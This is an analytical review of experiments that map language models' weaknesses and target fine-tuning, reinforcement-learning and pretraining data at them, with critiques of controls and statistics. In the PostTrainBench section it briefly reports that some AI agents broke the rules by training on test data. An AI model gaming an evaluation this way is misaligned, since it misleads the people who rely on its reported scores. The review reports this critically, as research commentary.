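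Gupta and colleagues do not give the students' scores before training, unlike the studies of EvalTree, STAT and AutoDetect, so their results rank the three kinds of data but don't show whether any of them improved a student. All three might have lowered Qwen3-8B's score on FinanceBench, with CRAFT's data lowering it the most. Fine-tuning did lower a score in the STAT experiments, where Qwen2.5-3B fell from 55.8% to 50.0% on MATH after training on MATH's original training set.

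The smaller leads could also be luck. CRAFT's error margins come from sampling several sets of answers from each trained student, so they do not cover differences between training runs. The EvalTree experiments used five seeds, and their standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.6 to 1.5 points between single runs, depending on the benchmark and the tree. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of roughly 1 to 2 points. Four of CRAFT's eight differences from untargeted data are 1.4 points or less.

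The study also compares using weak nodes from every level of the tree with using nodes from one fixed level, and the results add to this doubt. The standard version of CRAFT, which uses every level, gave Qwen3-4B a legal average of 50.4% in this comparison but 53.0% in the main results. Gupta and colleagues do not explain the difference, which is twice CRAFT's lead over EvalTree for that model in law. For Llama-3.1-8B in law, nodes from a fixed level led to averages of 43.6% and 40.1%, both below the 46.9% for untargeted data in the main results. If the two sets of results are comparable, targeting measured weaknesses can be worse than not targeting at all when the weaknesses are too broad or too narrow.

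The researchers argue that the students could not have gained by copying an answer style, because the training data has long answers and the tests need short ones. That rules out one format effect, but training on long answers may make a student worse at giving short ones. On MBE, a multiple-choice test for lawyers, Gemma-3-4B scored 15.8% after training on EvalTree's data and 24.2% after training on CRAFT's. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of the EvalTree student's answers may have been in a form that the grader could not read. With MBE included, CRAFT has the higher legal average for Gemma, but without it EvalTree would lead by 56.5% to 56.3%.

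The researchers' employer sells training data and would benefit from evidence that targeted data works. However, the researchers' tables include the unfavourable results, and the large gains for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B in finance are hard to explain by chance alone. Repeating the experiments independently, with several training runs and with the models also scored before training, would remove much of the doubt.

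### Whose weaknesses the data should target

An earlier experiment tested something that the EvalTree, STAT and CRAFT studies did not: whether the weaknesses have to be the student's own. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned students on about 1,000 questions from AutoDetect, their search for failures, with GPT-4's reference answers. They compared this data with questions from Self-Instruct, which has a language model write new tasks without any diagnosis. The results for Llama2-7b-Chat, in percent, were:

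| Test | Before training | Self-Instruct | AutoDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 32.3 | 35.7 | 42.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 18.9 | 21.5 | 25.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 13.4 | 14.6 | 18.7 |

On IFEval, Self-Instruct accounts for 3.4 points of the improvement and the search for another 6.8. On HumanEval, the gap between the two methods is only about seven of the 164 problems.

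The method that found more failures produced worse training data. OPRO, a general search method, found failures with 72.9% of its instruction-following questions, compared with 56.8% for AutoDetect. But OPRO's questions were more alike, and the student trained on them scored 34.8% on IFEval, lower than the student trained on AutoDetect's. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to OPRO's repeated use of the same few weaknesses.

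The researchers also trained Llama2-7b-Chat on questions that AutoDetect had written while testing GPT-3.5-turbo, and it improved less than it did with questions based on its own failures. This supports making a separate map for each model. However, GPT-3.5-turbo was the stronger model, so AutoDetect had probably written harder questions for it. Swapping questions between two equally strong models would separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of targeting a model's own weaknesses. Such a test might show little benefit from separate maps, since He and colleagues found that most of the common missing skills were the same for their Llama and Qwen students.

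A stricter version of this control gives the teacher a false description of the student. *Teaching the Harness* (2026) uses it in a related setting, where Claude Sonnet 5 teaches skills to an agent that runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The paper changes only the student's profile, describing it falsely as a frontier model in one case and as a tiny model with severe weaknesses in every skill in another. With the second profile, the teacher was usually worse than guessing at predicting which tasks the student would pass, even though it could watch the student's attempts. A fine-tuning experiment could use false weakness profiles in the same way. If they worked as well as true ones, the benefit would come from giving the teacher detailed instructions and not from the diagnosis.

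Targeted data from a tree may also be better because the tree divides a subject into many specific topics. A teacher given a precise topic and matching examples may write more varied or more useful questions than one told to cover "mathematics", even if the student has no particular weakness in that topic. An experimenter could test this by writing the same amount of data for random nodes of the same tree, but neither the EvalTree nor the CRAFT study did so. Gupta and colleagues attribute CRAFT's lead over untargeted data to the combination of building the hierarchy and targeting its weak nodes, without separating the two effects.

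| Control | Explanation it tests | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted data of the same size, from the same teacher | Any extra data would help | EvalTree, CRAFT |
| Random nodes from the same tree | Specific topics make better questions, weak or not | None of these studies |
| Another model's weaknesses | The same data would help every student | AutoDetect |
| A false profile | Any detailed description would help | *Teaching the Harness*, for agents |
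| Several training runs | One student was lucky | EvalTree |

Selecting existing questions avoids the problem with specific topics because the teacher writes no new questions, so STAT-Sel gives better evidence on this point than STAT-Syn. With Llama-3.2-3B, STAT-Sel scored 6.3 points higher than training on a broad sample of MATH's training questions with solutions from the same teacher. *LegendBench* (2026), a benchmark about reading chart legends, includes a similar test. Qwen3-8B was trained on either examples from the model's weakest areas or random examples from the benchmark, with the same training budget. Both sets improved accuracy on held-out questions, but the examples from weak areas improved it more.

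### Small students and stronger teachers

The students in the EvalTree, STAT and CRAFT experiments have between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. Their teachers were usually much better at the task. GPT-4o mini scores 69.1% on MATH, while the STAT students started at 26.0%, 44.0% and 55.8%. STAT's best gains were 8.5 points for the weakest student, 7.5 for the next and 3.6 for the strongest. Three students are too few to establish a trend, but one would expect this pattern if much of the benefit came from the teacher's knowledge.

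He and colleagues argue that the teacher need not be overwhelmingly stronger and suggest that a model might eventually teach itself. Their comparison with Qwen2.5-3B involved a gap of 13 points on MATH, so it does not test self-teaching. AutoDetect's results for larger students are also mixed. Llama2-70b-Chat gained 13.1 points on GSM8K, from 51.9%. Llama3-70b-Instruct gained 0.2 points on GSM8K, where it started at 92.2% and had little room to improve, but it gained 4.6 points on MATH, from 42.3%.

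A strong teacher is especially important for targeted data because a student's weak topics are often hard for the teacher too. GPT-4o mini, which wrote both the questions and the solutions in the EvalTree experiment, gets nearly a third of MATH wrong. If it makes more mistakes on the student's weak topics, targeted data will contain more wrong solutions than generic data. STAT-Syn's agreement check removes some wrong solutions, but it misses those where the teacher makes the same mistake twice.

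Some of the 7.7-point gain over the untrained student may come from learning the answer format. The student, DeepSeek-Coder-Base, had not been trained to follow instructions, and DS-1000 requires it to write only the code missing from a given program. The generic training examples teach the same format, so the comparison with them is a better measure of targeting than the 7.7-point gain.

All these experiments also use the same remedy, a set of worked examples. *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that even a precise diagnosis of a weakness can leave several possible remedies. A fair test would compare the examples with a remedy that takes less work, such as a short instruction.

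The developer of a leading model may have no stronger model to use as a teacher. It could instead pay experts to write examples, or generate problems whose answers a program can check and train the model on those problems with reinforcement learning. These fine-tuning experiments do not measure how well a weakness profile would guide the choice of either kind of data.

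## Experiments that measure and retrain in repeated rounds

The fine-tuning experiments with EvalTree, STAT and CRAFT each mapped a student once and used that map to choose its training data. Reusing the map for a second round is risky because the first round has changed the student. Suppose a student scores 40% in algebra and 50% in geometry, and training on 5,000 algebra problems raises its algebra score to 65%. Anyone using the old map would choose algebra for the next 5,000 problems too, although geometry is now the weaker subject. The first round may also have lowered another score, and the old map would not show the drop.

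Measuring a model again takes time and new questions, so it is worthwhile only if the new map leads to better training data than the old one would.

### Whether a second look improves the data

DataEnvGym (Khan et al., 2024) tests the effect of showing a teacher, which guides the choice of training data, how its student model is doing. It compares two identical teachers with the same job, only one of which sees the student's results, in three settings. In the open-ended setting, the teacher reads a list of the student's marked answers and specifies each new training example. In the skill-list setting, a language model first sorts the answers by skill. In the skill-tree setting, the teacher only decides, for each skill, whether to add new subskills or move data among the existing ones, and a separate program writes the examples.

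Teachers that saw the student's results outperformed those that didn't by 3.5 points in the open-ended setting, 2.05 with the skill list and 1.08 with the skill tree. For comparison, training raised the students' scores by an average of 4.82 points on MATH and 1.80 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The advantage may shrink in the more structured settings because a teacher with fewer choices can do less with the information. Some of the advantage may also come from the questions in the list, which show the teacher what the test is like as well as what the student gets wrong.

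*Know What You Don't Know* follows the effect over three rounds. Its method, EvoSyn, writes practice tasks for a tool-using agent built on Qwen3-8B. After each round, a language model studies the agent's results on diagnostic tasks, which are separate from the official test, and moves the budget for new tasks towards weak or neglected types. Researchers call a training plan that shifts in this way an adaptive curriculum. In the control, later rounds add more tasks without any feedback. The table shows the success rate on CAR-Bench, a test of in-car assistants, in percent:

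| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned without feedback | 60.7 | 62.7 | 61.3 |
| Planned with feedback | 60.7 | 65.5 | 72.6 |

Most of the advantage appears in the third round, so an experiment with a single retraining would not have shown it. The final gap was smaller on a test of airline customer service, at 71.3% to 66.0%. Both versions started from the same budget of proposed tasks, so the advantage is good evidence that the student's results improved the plan.

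The feedback also changed the categories on the map. EvoSyn's first list sorted tasks by features such as the customer's request and the expected outcome. But an agent that fails at changing flights may be struggling with arithmetic or with ordering several steps, and training on more flight changes of the same kind might not help. EvoSyn can therefore add one new category per round. It first added the number of actions that change something, and later the number that only look something up.

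A model that had not seen the agent's failures proposed six categories, but neither of these two. This shows that the feedback affected the choice, but not that training on the six would have worked less well, because the comparison counts the categories chosen with feedback as the right answers.

A new measurement is even more useful if it shows what kind of data is missing. In *Programming with Data*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2026) extract facts, the relations between them and longer chains of reasoning from textbooks in 16 disciplines. They write training examples from the facts and relations, and test questions from the chains. When the model being trained gets a question wrong, their program checks whether the model has not learned one of the facts or has learned them all but cannot combine them. The program writes contrasting definitions if a fact is missing, and worked reasoning if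 the model cannot combine the facts. It then mixes these examples with material the model has already mastered, so that the next round of training does not undo the last.

Pan and colleagues report that every round of repair improved every model they tried, and that a 32-billion-parameter model outscored GPT-5.4 after one round. However, the test in that comparison was made from the same textbooks as the training data, and GPT-5.4 had not received that training.

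### Why the hardest problems can teach a model nothing

In reinforcement learning, the lowest scores on a map can be the worst places to look for training problems. GRPO, the method that followed fine-tuning in the STAT experiments, gives each attempt *i* at a problem a reward *r*ᵢ, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then compares the attempt with the whole group of attempts at the same problem:

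*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group)

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets 1.73, which makes the model more likely to answer that way, and each wrong one gets −0.58, which makes it less likely. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero and the problem has no effect on the model.

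When a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong attempts is

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

The chance of a usable group is 99% for a problem that the model solves half the time and 90% for one that it solves a quarter of the time. For a problem that it solves once in 100 attempts, the chance is 8%, so more than nine tenths of the computing time spent on such problems is wasted. The useful problems also change as the model improves. If its success rate on a problem rises from 25% to 99%, the chance of a usable group falls from 90% to 8%.

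To fix a severe weakness this way, a developer needs problems that exercise the weak ability but that the model can sometimes solve.

### SwS: new problems from old failures

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, write such problems automatically. They begin with 200 steps of reinforcement learning on an ordinary set of problems (for their smaller models, the 12,000 problems of MATH-12k). This first stage removes failures that are easy to fix. Before it, a model gets many problems wrong only because it has not adapted to the task, so a map drawn then would include weaknesses that disappear after a little training.

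During this stage, the program records the model's accuracy on every problem in each pass through the data. A problem counts as a failure if the model's accuracy on it never reaches 50% and trends downward. A problem that goes from 45% to 30% to 20% is a failure, but one that goes from 10% to 20% to 40% is not, because the model is still learning it. As written, the formula also excludes a problem that stays at 0%, since a flat line has no downward slope, although the description in words includes it. For Qwen2.5-7B, 915 of the 12,000 problems were failures.

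Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model, then lists the mathematical concepts in each failed problem. The program recombines concepts from the same subject, favouring those that often occur together or have similar meanings, and Llama writes a new problem for each combination. For one failed problem about points on either side of a triangle, Llama listed concepts such as the properties of equilateral triangles and distances in space. One of the resulting problems, which the student solved half the time, asks for the distance from a point to the centre of a circle, given two tangents.

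The checks reject most of the new problems. In the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter student, two judge models rejected 78% of the problems that reached them. A reasoning model answers each remaining problem several times, and the program drops the problem if fewer than half of the answers agree. Finally, the student attempts each remaining problem eight times, and the program keeps only those the student answers correctly two to six times (25% to 75%).

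The lower limit removes faulty problems as well as hard ones. In one problem, *D* was the midpoint of a side, but one half of that side was 3 longer than the other, which is impossible. Its reference answer was 15/2, which the student never gave.

To divide the new problems among subjects, Liang and colleagues use the failure rates from the first stage. If *N* is the total number of problems and *F*ᵢ is the failure rate in subject *i*, the subject receives

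*n*ᵢ = *N* × *F*ᵢ/Σⱼ *F*ⱼ

Each student received 40,000 new problems, divided among subjects in proportion to failure rate. With four subjects and failure rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the split would be 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000. Halving all four rates would not change the split. The number of problems in a subject doesn't matter either. A subject with 40 failures in 100 problems gets four times as much data as one with 500 failures in 5,000, whereas STAT, which counts failures, would give more to the second.

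The student then trains for another 600 steps on the old and new problems together. At each step, the program skips any problem that the student currently solves less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. The selection of individual problems therefore keeps adapting, but SwS measures the subjects only once and retrains only once.

### How much of the gain comes from targeting

The main comparison is with students that spent the second stage on the old problems alone. The first two columns of figures give the average over eight mathematics tests, in percent:

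| Student | Old problems only | With SwS problems | Reported gain | Gain with AIME averaged over 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.4 | 42.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7 | 56.7 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.9 | 58.3 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.7 | 68.4 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

The reported averages use a single attempt at each AIME problem. On AIME 2025, the 32B student trained on old problems solved two of the 30 problems and the SwS student solved 12. That test accounts for more than half of the reported gain of 7.7 points. Over 32 attempts, the first student scored 24.6% on it and the SwS student 31.8%, so the last column is a better guide. For the 7B student, the average gain on the five tests with more than 100 problems was 5.6 points.

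These gains still look real, but they can't be credited to the diagnosis. The control students kept practising the same problems, many of which had no effect because the students could already solve them. The SwS students had 40,000 new problems of suitable difficulty, with answers from a strong reasoning model. Liang and colleagues did not run a fair control, which would use 40,000 new problems that passed the same checks but were not targeted at the student's weaknesses.

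They ran something close to it with existing problems. They chose 40,000 problems from Big-Math, a large public collection, for their similarity to those the student, Qwen2.5-7B, had failed, and compared them with 40,000 chosen at random. The targeted problems led to higher accuracy, both across all the tests and on the hardest ones. But the student quickly mastered the random problems, which then stopped having any effect, so the targeted set may have worked better mainly because it was harder.

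A separate experiment by Liang and colleagues makes this more plausible. They sorted the new problems by difficulty and found that easy ones raised scores fastest but then stopped helping, while medium and hard ones kept helping for longer. Training on problems picked at random from those the student solves 25% to 75% of the time would show whether the subject matters once the difficulty is right.

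### Rounds without a stronger teacher

Because the developer of a leading model may have no stronger teacher, Liang and colleagues also tried a supposedly weaker one, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. It answered 80.6% of 500 MATH questions correctly. The researchers then removed questions on which its answers were inconsistent or the student rarely agreed with it, and 97.5% of its answers to the remaining 407 were correct. The student's agreement is a useful check because the two models rarely make the same mistake. But the check also removes every question that the student cannot yet solve, including those in areas where it is severely weak.

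The student improved, but this teacher was weaker than the student in only one of MATH's seven subjects, geometry. The student gained most where the teacher's lead was large. Its precalculus score rose by 11.4 points, in a subject where the teacher started 8 points ahead, while its geometry score rose by 0.7 points.

In a stricter test, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did every job itself, from writing the problems to answering them. It averaged 57.8%, compared with 56.6% for a version that had only the ordinary reinforcement learning, but its AIME scores over 32 attempts were 1.8 and 4.5 points lower. The model rated its own problems leniently, and it could already solve nearly half of them every time.

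Later work with agents has had more success. In *ClawLoop* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.6-27B writes its own computer tasks, such as reconciling records from several files. The model writes a program that generates the files and calculates the answer, so the answer key doesn't depend on the model's ability to solve the task. After training, the model attempts tasks it hasn't trained on, summarizes why it failed, and uses the most common reasons to plan the next 1,024 tasks.

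After three rounds, the model's score on SkillsBench, which covers 11 professional fields, had risen from 46.3 to 57.2. Its score on Claw-Eval-Live, a test of everyday office work, rose from 69.3 to 76.9, and on ClawGym-Bench, another test of work with files, from 67.6 to 68.4. Scores levelled off around the third round on the last two tests but kept rising on SkillsBench. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model took longer to run out of new kinds of task on SkillsBench because it covers more fields.

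The diagnostic attempts used to update the map took only 30 of the 2,375 hours of processor time in one round. The largest share, 984 hours, went to trying out the new tasks to find those of suitable difficulty. If these proportions are typical, saving processor time is a poor reason to keep using an old map.

It is less clear whether the diagnosis helped, because the main experiments never remove it. They only remove one source of tasks or vary the difficulty and the number of rounds. Training on the finished tasks also improved two smaller models whose weaknesses nobody had measured. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on Claw-Eval-Live rose from 32.4 to 48.0. The smaller models may share the larger model's weaknesses, or the tasks may be useful training for any model.

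### Agents that run the whole cycle

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave the entire job to AI agents, whereas in the experiments above researchers designed the cycle and language models carried out the steps. Each agent had ten hours on one H100 graphics processor to raise a small model's score on one benchmark. Pairing each of four models with each of seven benchmarks gave 28 jobs. The agents could search the web and choose any data and training method, but they could not train on the test questions or submit a different model. A language model checked the runs, and any run that broke the rules received the untrained model's score.

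The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an average of 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official versions trained by the models' developers. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, but reached 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Adding these examples therefore produced about two thirds of the best agent's improvement without any training. The untrained models' scores often understated their knowledge because they failed to answer in the required form. On the science test GPQA, for example, they averaged 8.5%, although guessing would give 25%.

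The average doesn't show that agents did very well on one kind of task, function calling, in which a model has to turn a request into an exact command for another program. An agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a function-calling benchmark, while Google's official version scored 67%. The agent had to train for only this task, whereas Google had trained its version for many others too. Some agents broke the rules by training on test data, including this one in other runs on the same benchmark, so the 89% is only as reliable as the check for such training in that run.

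DataEnvGym and *Know What You Don't Know* test diagnosis by comparing training plans made with and without the student's results. PostTrainBench tests whether an agent can raise a given score by any permitted means. The agent might study the model's errors, but it might also find a good public dataset, fix the answer format, or try several settings and keep the best.

The job can require little diagnosis, as a run described by Rank and colleagues shows. Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a model's score on HumanEval, a programming test. It downloaded a public set of programming examples, but the first training run was too slow and timed out. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again, and the model scored 28.7% on 150 of the test's 164 questions. After training on 30,000 examples for twice as many passes, the model scored 37.3%.

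Repeated measuring and retraining is normal. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) analyses 1,338 agent runs, which averaged 3.8 training runs and 13.8 evaluations each. When an agent checks the target score this often, some of its gains can be due to chance.

### Newer agents and higher scores

Scores on PostTrainBench have risen quickly. *AutoTrainess* gives an agent ready-made tools and instructions for preparing data, training, testing and keeping records. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) built ANDES, a tool that writes training data. The agent divides the target benchmark into broad abilities and requests a batch of data for each. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) has an agent list possible methods from more than 300 research papers and then change one part of the training process at a time.

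| Model or agent | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained models | 7.5 |
| Untrained models, shown examples | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, best agent in March 2026 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with *AutoTrainess* | 26.9 |
| GLM-4.7 with ANDES | 33.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without special tools | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 with *TrainExplorer* | 39.0 |
| Official versions | 51.1 |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and the official versions come from the comparison in *TrainExplorer*. Newer scores may not be comparable with those in this table, because the benchmark has changed. According to *RSI-Prime* (2026), version 1.2 has six tasks and no longer includes function calling, the task on which agents do best. Removing that task and scaling up the other weights to match would lower the 39.0% to about 34.8% and the official 51.1% to about 48.4%.

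The details of these tools don't support crediting their gains to better diagnosis, even though most of them include some kind of error report. GLM-4.7 rose from 7.5% to 33.4% with ANDES, but without it the agent had not improved on the untrained models at all, so the comparison is between having a working source of data and having none. The report that ANDES returns after each batch also describes the data, for instance whether the problems are too repetitive, rather than the student's errors.

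*AutoTrainess* comes closer, with a testing tool that makes the agent read 15 random answers and decide whether each main type of failure comes from the data, the training or the way the model is run. In a trial with Qwen3-4B, removing this tool lowered the score from 32.6% to 24.0%. But the tool also helps the agent run its tests correctly, and without it the share of test commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 22.8%. The lower score may therefore be due more to the failed tests than to the loss of the diagnosis. Removing the data tools, which direct the agent to choose data according to earlier failures, lowered the score by only 3.5 points.

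*TrainExplorer* allows its agent to make only one change at a time. An agent that adds worked solutions to the data and changes the training settings in the same run cannot tell which change raised the score. On Qwen3-1.7B, the full system reached 37.8%, and a version without this rule reached 34.2%. A single AIME problem, worth about 0.75 points of the average, accounts for part of that gap. The result is modest evidence that controlled comparisons help an agent, whether or not it maps the student's abilities.

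### Training one general model against a hidden test

PostTrainBench favors specialized models, because the agent trains a separate model for each benchmark and knows in advance which benchmark will be used to score it. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, in which four agents running Claude Opus 5.5 had to turn Qwen3-4B-Base into one model that was good at six abilities. The agents could see every score and marked answer on six development benchmarks, but they did not know about a second set of benchmarks that tested the same abilities with different questions.

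After 104 hours, the agents' model scored 67.3% on the development benchmarks, up from 15.9%, while the official version of the same model scored 66.5%. On the hidden benchmarks, the agents' model rose from 9.2% to 48.2%, while the official version scored 47.9%. The two models are about equal, and the official version was slightly ahead on the development benchmarks (66.4% to 66.1%) under the test settings that the agents used during the run. The agents' model also matched the official version on questions that the agents had never seen, so they had not just tuned it to the development tests.

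The agents also had far more computing power than those in PostTrainBench. They used four machines with eight processors each for 104 hours, or about 3,300 processor-hours, compared with ten for each PostTrainBench job. The whole run cost about $12,000.

The full record kept by Zhou and colleagues doesn't look much like a careful cycle of mapping and targeting. Within an hour, all four agents had chosen the same public collection of worked reasoning, and the alternatives they tried later did worse. Most of the further progress came from combining known training methods and merging each other's models. The agents noticed data that was too long, too easy or in the wrong format, but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. Much of the public data had come from stronger models, so the ban on outside teachers was only partial.

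Other designers have begun to separate the scores that guide an agent from its final scores. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), which covers images, sound and video, gives agents development scores and examples to diagnose but hides the final questions, answers and results. It uses 558 questions from MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, for development and 1,172 for the final test.

A hidden test shows whether an improvement is general, but not whether a map of abilities helped to produce it. To test whether the map helped, a researcher could run the same agents twice with the same budget, once with scores and marked answers for each ability and once with only the overall average. At the prices in the Athanor experiment, one pair of runs would cost about $24,000, and the researcher would need several pairs to rule out luck.

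## Pretraining experiments that choose text by target ability

Every student in the earlier experiments had been pretrained before anyone mapped its abilities. When a developer chooses pretraining text, the new model doesn't exist yet and has no weakness profile, so the developer starts from a list of abilities the model should have, usually taken from benchmarks. The developer selects from existing text, mostly from the web, instead of having a teacher write questions. One public collection, DCLM-RefinedWeb, contains 24 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and such collections can have over ten billion documents. A developer can also leave text out to withhold a dangerous ability, but the experiments below choose text to build abilities.

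Pretraining a model on 1.4 trillion tokens also takes more than a million times as much computing as fine-tuning it on a million tokens, so nobody can try hundreds of selections of text at full size. Researchers instead use results from existing models, train much smaller ones, or measure how closely each document resembles the target tests. Because small models often do no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, many of these studies measure bits per byte, which is how poorly the model predicts the text of the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length.

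### Borrowing results from existing models

Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, chose text without training any trial models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and it rises and falls with the loss. If the models that predict a website's text well also tend to do well on a benchmark, the method picks that website's text for training. For each website *j*, it calculates

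γⱼ = Σ sign(*y*ₖ − *y*ₗ)(rankⱼ(*x*ₖ) − rankⱼ(*x*ₗ))

over all pairs of models *k* and *l*. Here *y* is a model's error rate on the benchmark, *x* is its loss on the website's text, and the models are ranked from lowest loss to highest. Sign(*y*ₖ − *y*ₗ) is 1 if model *k* makes more errors than model *l* and −1 if it makes fewer.

Here is an invented example with three models and two websites. The ranks are in brackets.

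| | Benchmark errors | Loss on a chemistry site | Loss on a celebrity news site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 20% | 0.7 (1) | 0.9 (3) |
| Model Y | 40% | 0.8 (2) | 0.7 (1) |
| Model Z | 60% | 0.9 (3) | 0.8 (2) |

If each pair is counted once, the chemistry site gets (2 − 1) + (3 − 1) + (3 − 2) = 4, and the celebrity site gets (1 − 3) + (2 − 3) + (2 − 1) = −2. The method would therefore take the chemistry site's text first. It continues down the list of sites, using each site's text once, until it has enough. A simple classifier then learns to recognize pages like the selected ones, so the method can choose individual pages from a larger collection.

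Thrush and colleagues used 90 public models and 9,841 websites, then trained models with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens to compare seven ways of selecting text. They used eight tests, four of them in languages other than English. Their method ranked 1.75 on average, compared with 3.75 for random selection and 4.5 for DSIR, which matches short word sequences in the text to those in the target. A handmade quality classifier did slightly better, at 1.375, but only when the researchers also filtered the text by hand for the language of each test.

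Stronger models predict almost all text better, as the general factor would suggest, so only differences between websites can guide the choice of text. The researchers ran follow-up experiments, which they had announced in advance, with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The method clearly helped on a raw collection of web text, and helped more as the models grew. It gave no benefit on a collection that others had already filtered heavily. Nearly all the correlations in that collection were between 0.29 and 0.33, so they gave little basis for choosing some websites over others.

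*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) later used the same kind of measurement to study the benchmarks themselves. For each benchmark, it identified about 30 tokens in web text whose perplexity helps to predict models' scores. Two benchmarks probably test similar abilities if models predict both sets of tokens about equally well.

### Skills that help with other skills

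The best text for teaching a model an ability may not be about that ability. In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) define a skill as a behavior with an associated set of data, where training on part of the set improves results on the rest. They draw an arrow from skill A to skill B if a model can learn B from a mixture of data for both skills with no more data in total than it would need from B's data alone.

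For example, the researchers trained one model only on writing questions in Spanish. They trained another for the same number of steps on equal parts of four tasks: writing and answering questions in Spanish and in English. The second model's loss on writing Spanish questions was 4.1% lower, although it was trained on a quarter as much data for that task.

The arrows form a graph, and its density shows whether choosing data by skill can help. When the researchers grouped one dataset by type of instruction, 97.4% of the possible arrows were present. Almost every group helped every other group, and sampling the groups equally was barely better than random sampling. In a collection of legal text grouped by source, only 3.9% of the possible arrows were present, so the best way to learn a skill was to train on its own data. A large set of language tasks fell in between, at 42.7%.

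The Skill-It algorithm measures the losses during training and updates the share *p*ᵢ of the data that each skill receives:

new *p*ᵢ ∝ old *p*ᵢ × exp(η Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*L*ⱼ)

*L*ⱼ is the current loss on skill *j*, *A*ᵢⱼ measures how much training on skill *i* helps skill *j*, and η sets the size of the change. The matrix *A* contains measured gains that a developer would otherwise have to guess.

Suppose that training on English questions helps English with strength 0.5 and Spanish with strength 0.3, while training on Spanish questions helps only Spanish, with strength 0.5. Both losses are 2, η is 0.5, and each language has half the data. English gets 57% of the data in the next round, because training on English questions helps with both languages. If the English loss falls to 0.5 while the Spanish loss stays at 2, the English share starts to fall again.

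For their main result, Chen and colleagues continued pretraining a 3-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on a trillion tokens. The model scored higher on a set of standard tests after another billion tokens in Skill-It's proportions than after three billion split equally among the seven data sources. This is good evidence that the proportions matter, but the experiment didn't test the order of learning, because the algorithm set the proportions once and kept them fixed. The algorithm also chose the proportions using tasks from the same collection of tests used to measure the result.

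*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a later paper led by Skill-It's first author, compared several methods on six combinations of data sources, using models with 160 million parameters. Skill-It beat an equal split on five of the six when it had enough extra training runs to measure how the sources affect one another, but on only three when it had to learn the proportions from much shorter runs. No earlier method beat the equal split on all six, and one had a perplexity 6.9 points worse on one combination. The paper's new method, also called Aioli, estimates the sources' effects on one another during the main training run. It beat the equal split on all six, but by an average of only 0.27 points on perplexities between about 17 and 47.

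### Setting the mixture from benchmark results

A data mixture is the set of shares that different groups of text receive in training. Finding the best mixture directly is usually impractical because each candidate needs its own trained model (*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, 2026). In *Olmix* (2026), Chen, Murray and colleagues therefore use small models to predict which mixture will suit a large one. They developed this three-step method for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

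1. **Train small models.** For 24 web topics, the recommended minimum is 75 models, each trained on a different mixture. The models have 30 million parameters, and every one takes the same 52 tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.
2. **Fit a curve for each test.** The predicted bits per byte on test *i* are *c*ᵢ + exp(Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*p*ⱼ), where *p*ⱼ is the share of topic *j*. Suppose that, for a science test, *c* is 0.5 and *A* is −1 for science text and 0 for sport. Raising the share of science text from 20% to 50% would lower the prediction from 1.32 to 1.11.
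3. **Choose the mixture.** The program looks for the lowest average prediction over all the tests. It also limits how often any text repeats and keeps the mixture fairly close to the natural one, because the predictions are imperfect.

The limit on repetition matters because useful text can run out. If code makes up 5% of the available text and the developer wants it to fill 40% of a training run as large as the whole collection, the model will see each piece of code eight times, while the researchers usually allow four.

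Small models were a reasonable guide to how mixtures would rank for larger ones. The ranking of mixtures from 30-million-parameter models had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from billion-parameter models. For models with only a million parameters, the correlation was 0.73.

The second step also tests whether separate scores are more useful than an average. Curves for single tests predicted the results of new mixtures much better (correlation 0.98) than one curve for the average (0.87). The resulting large models differed less, at 0.765 and 0.774 bits per byte, where lower is better. Curves for three broad families of tests led to 0.777, slightly worse than the average, so the extra detail is less certain to help the final model than to help prediction.

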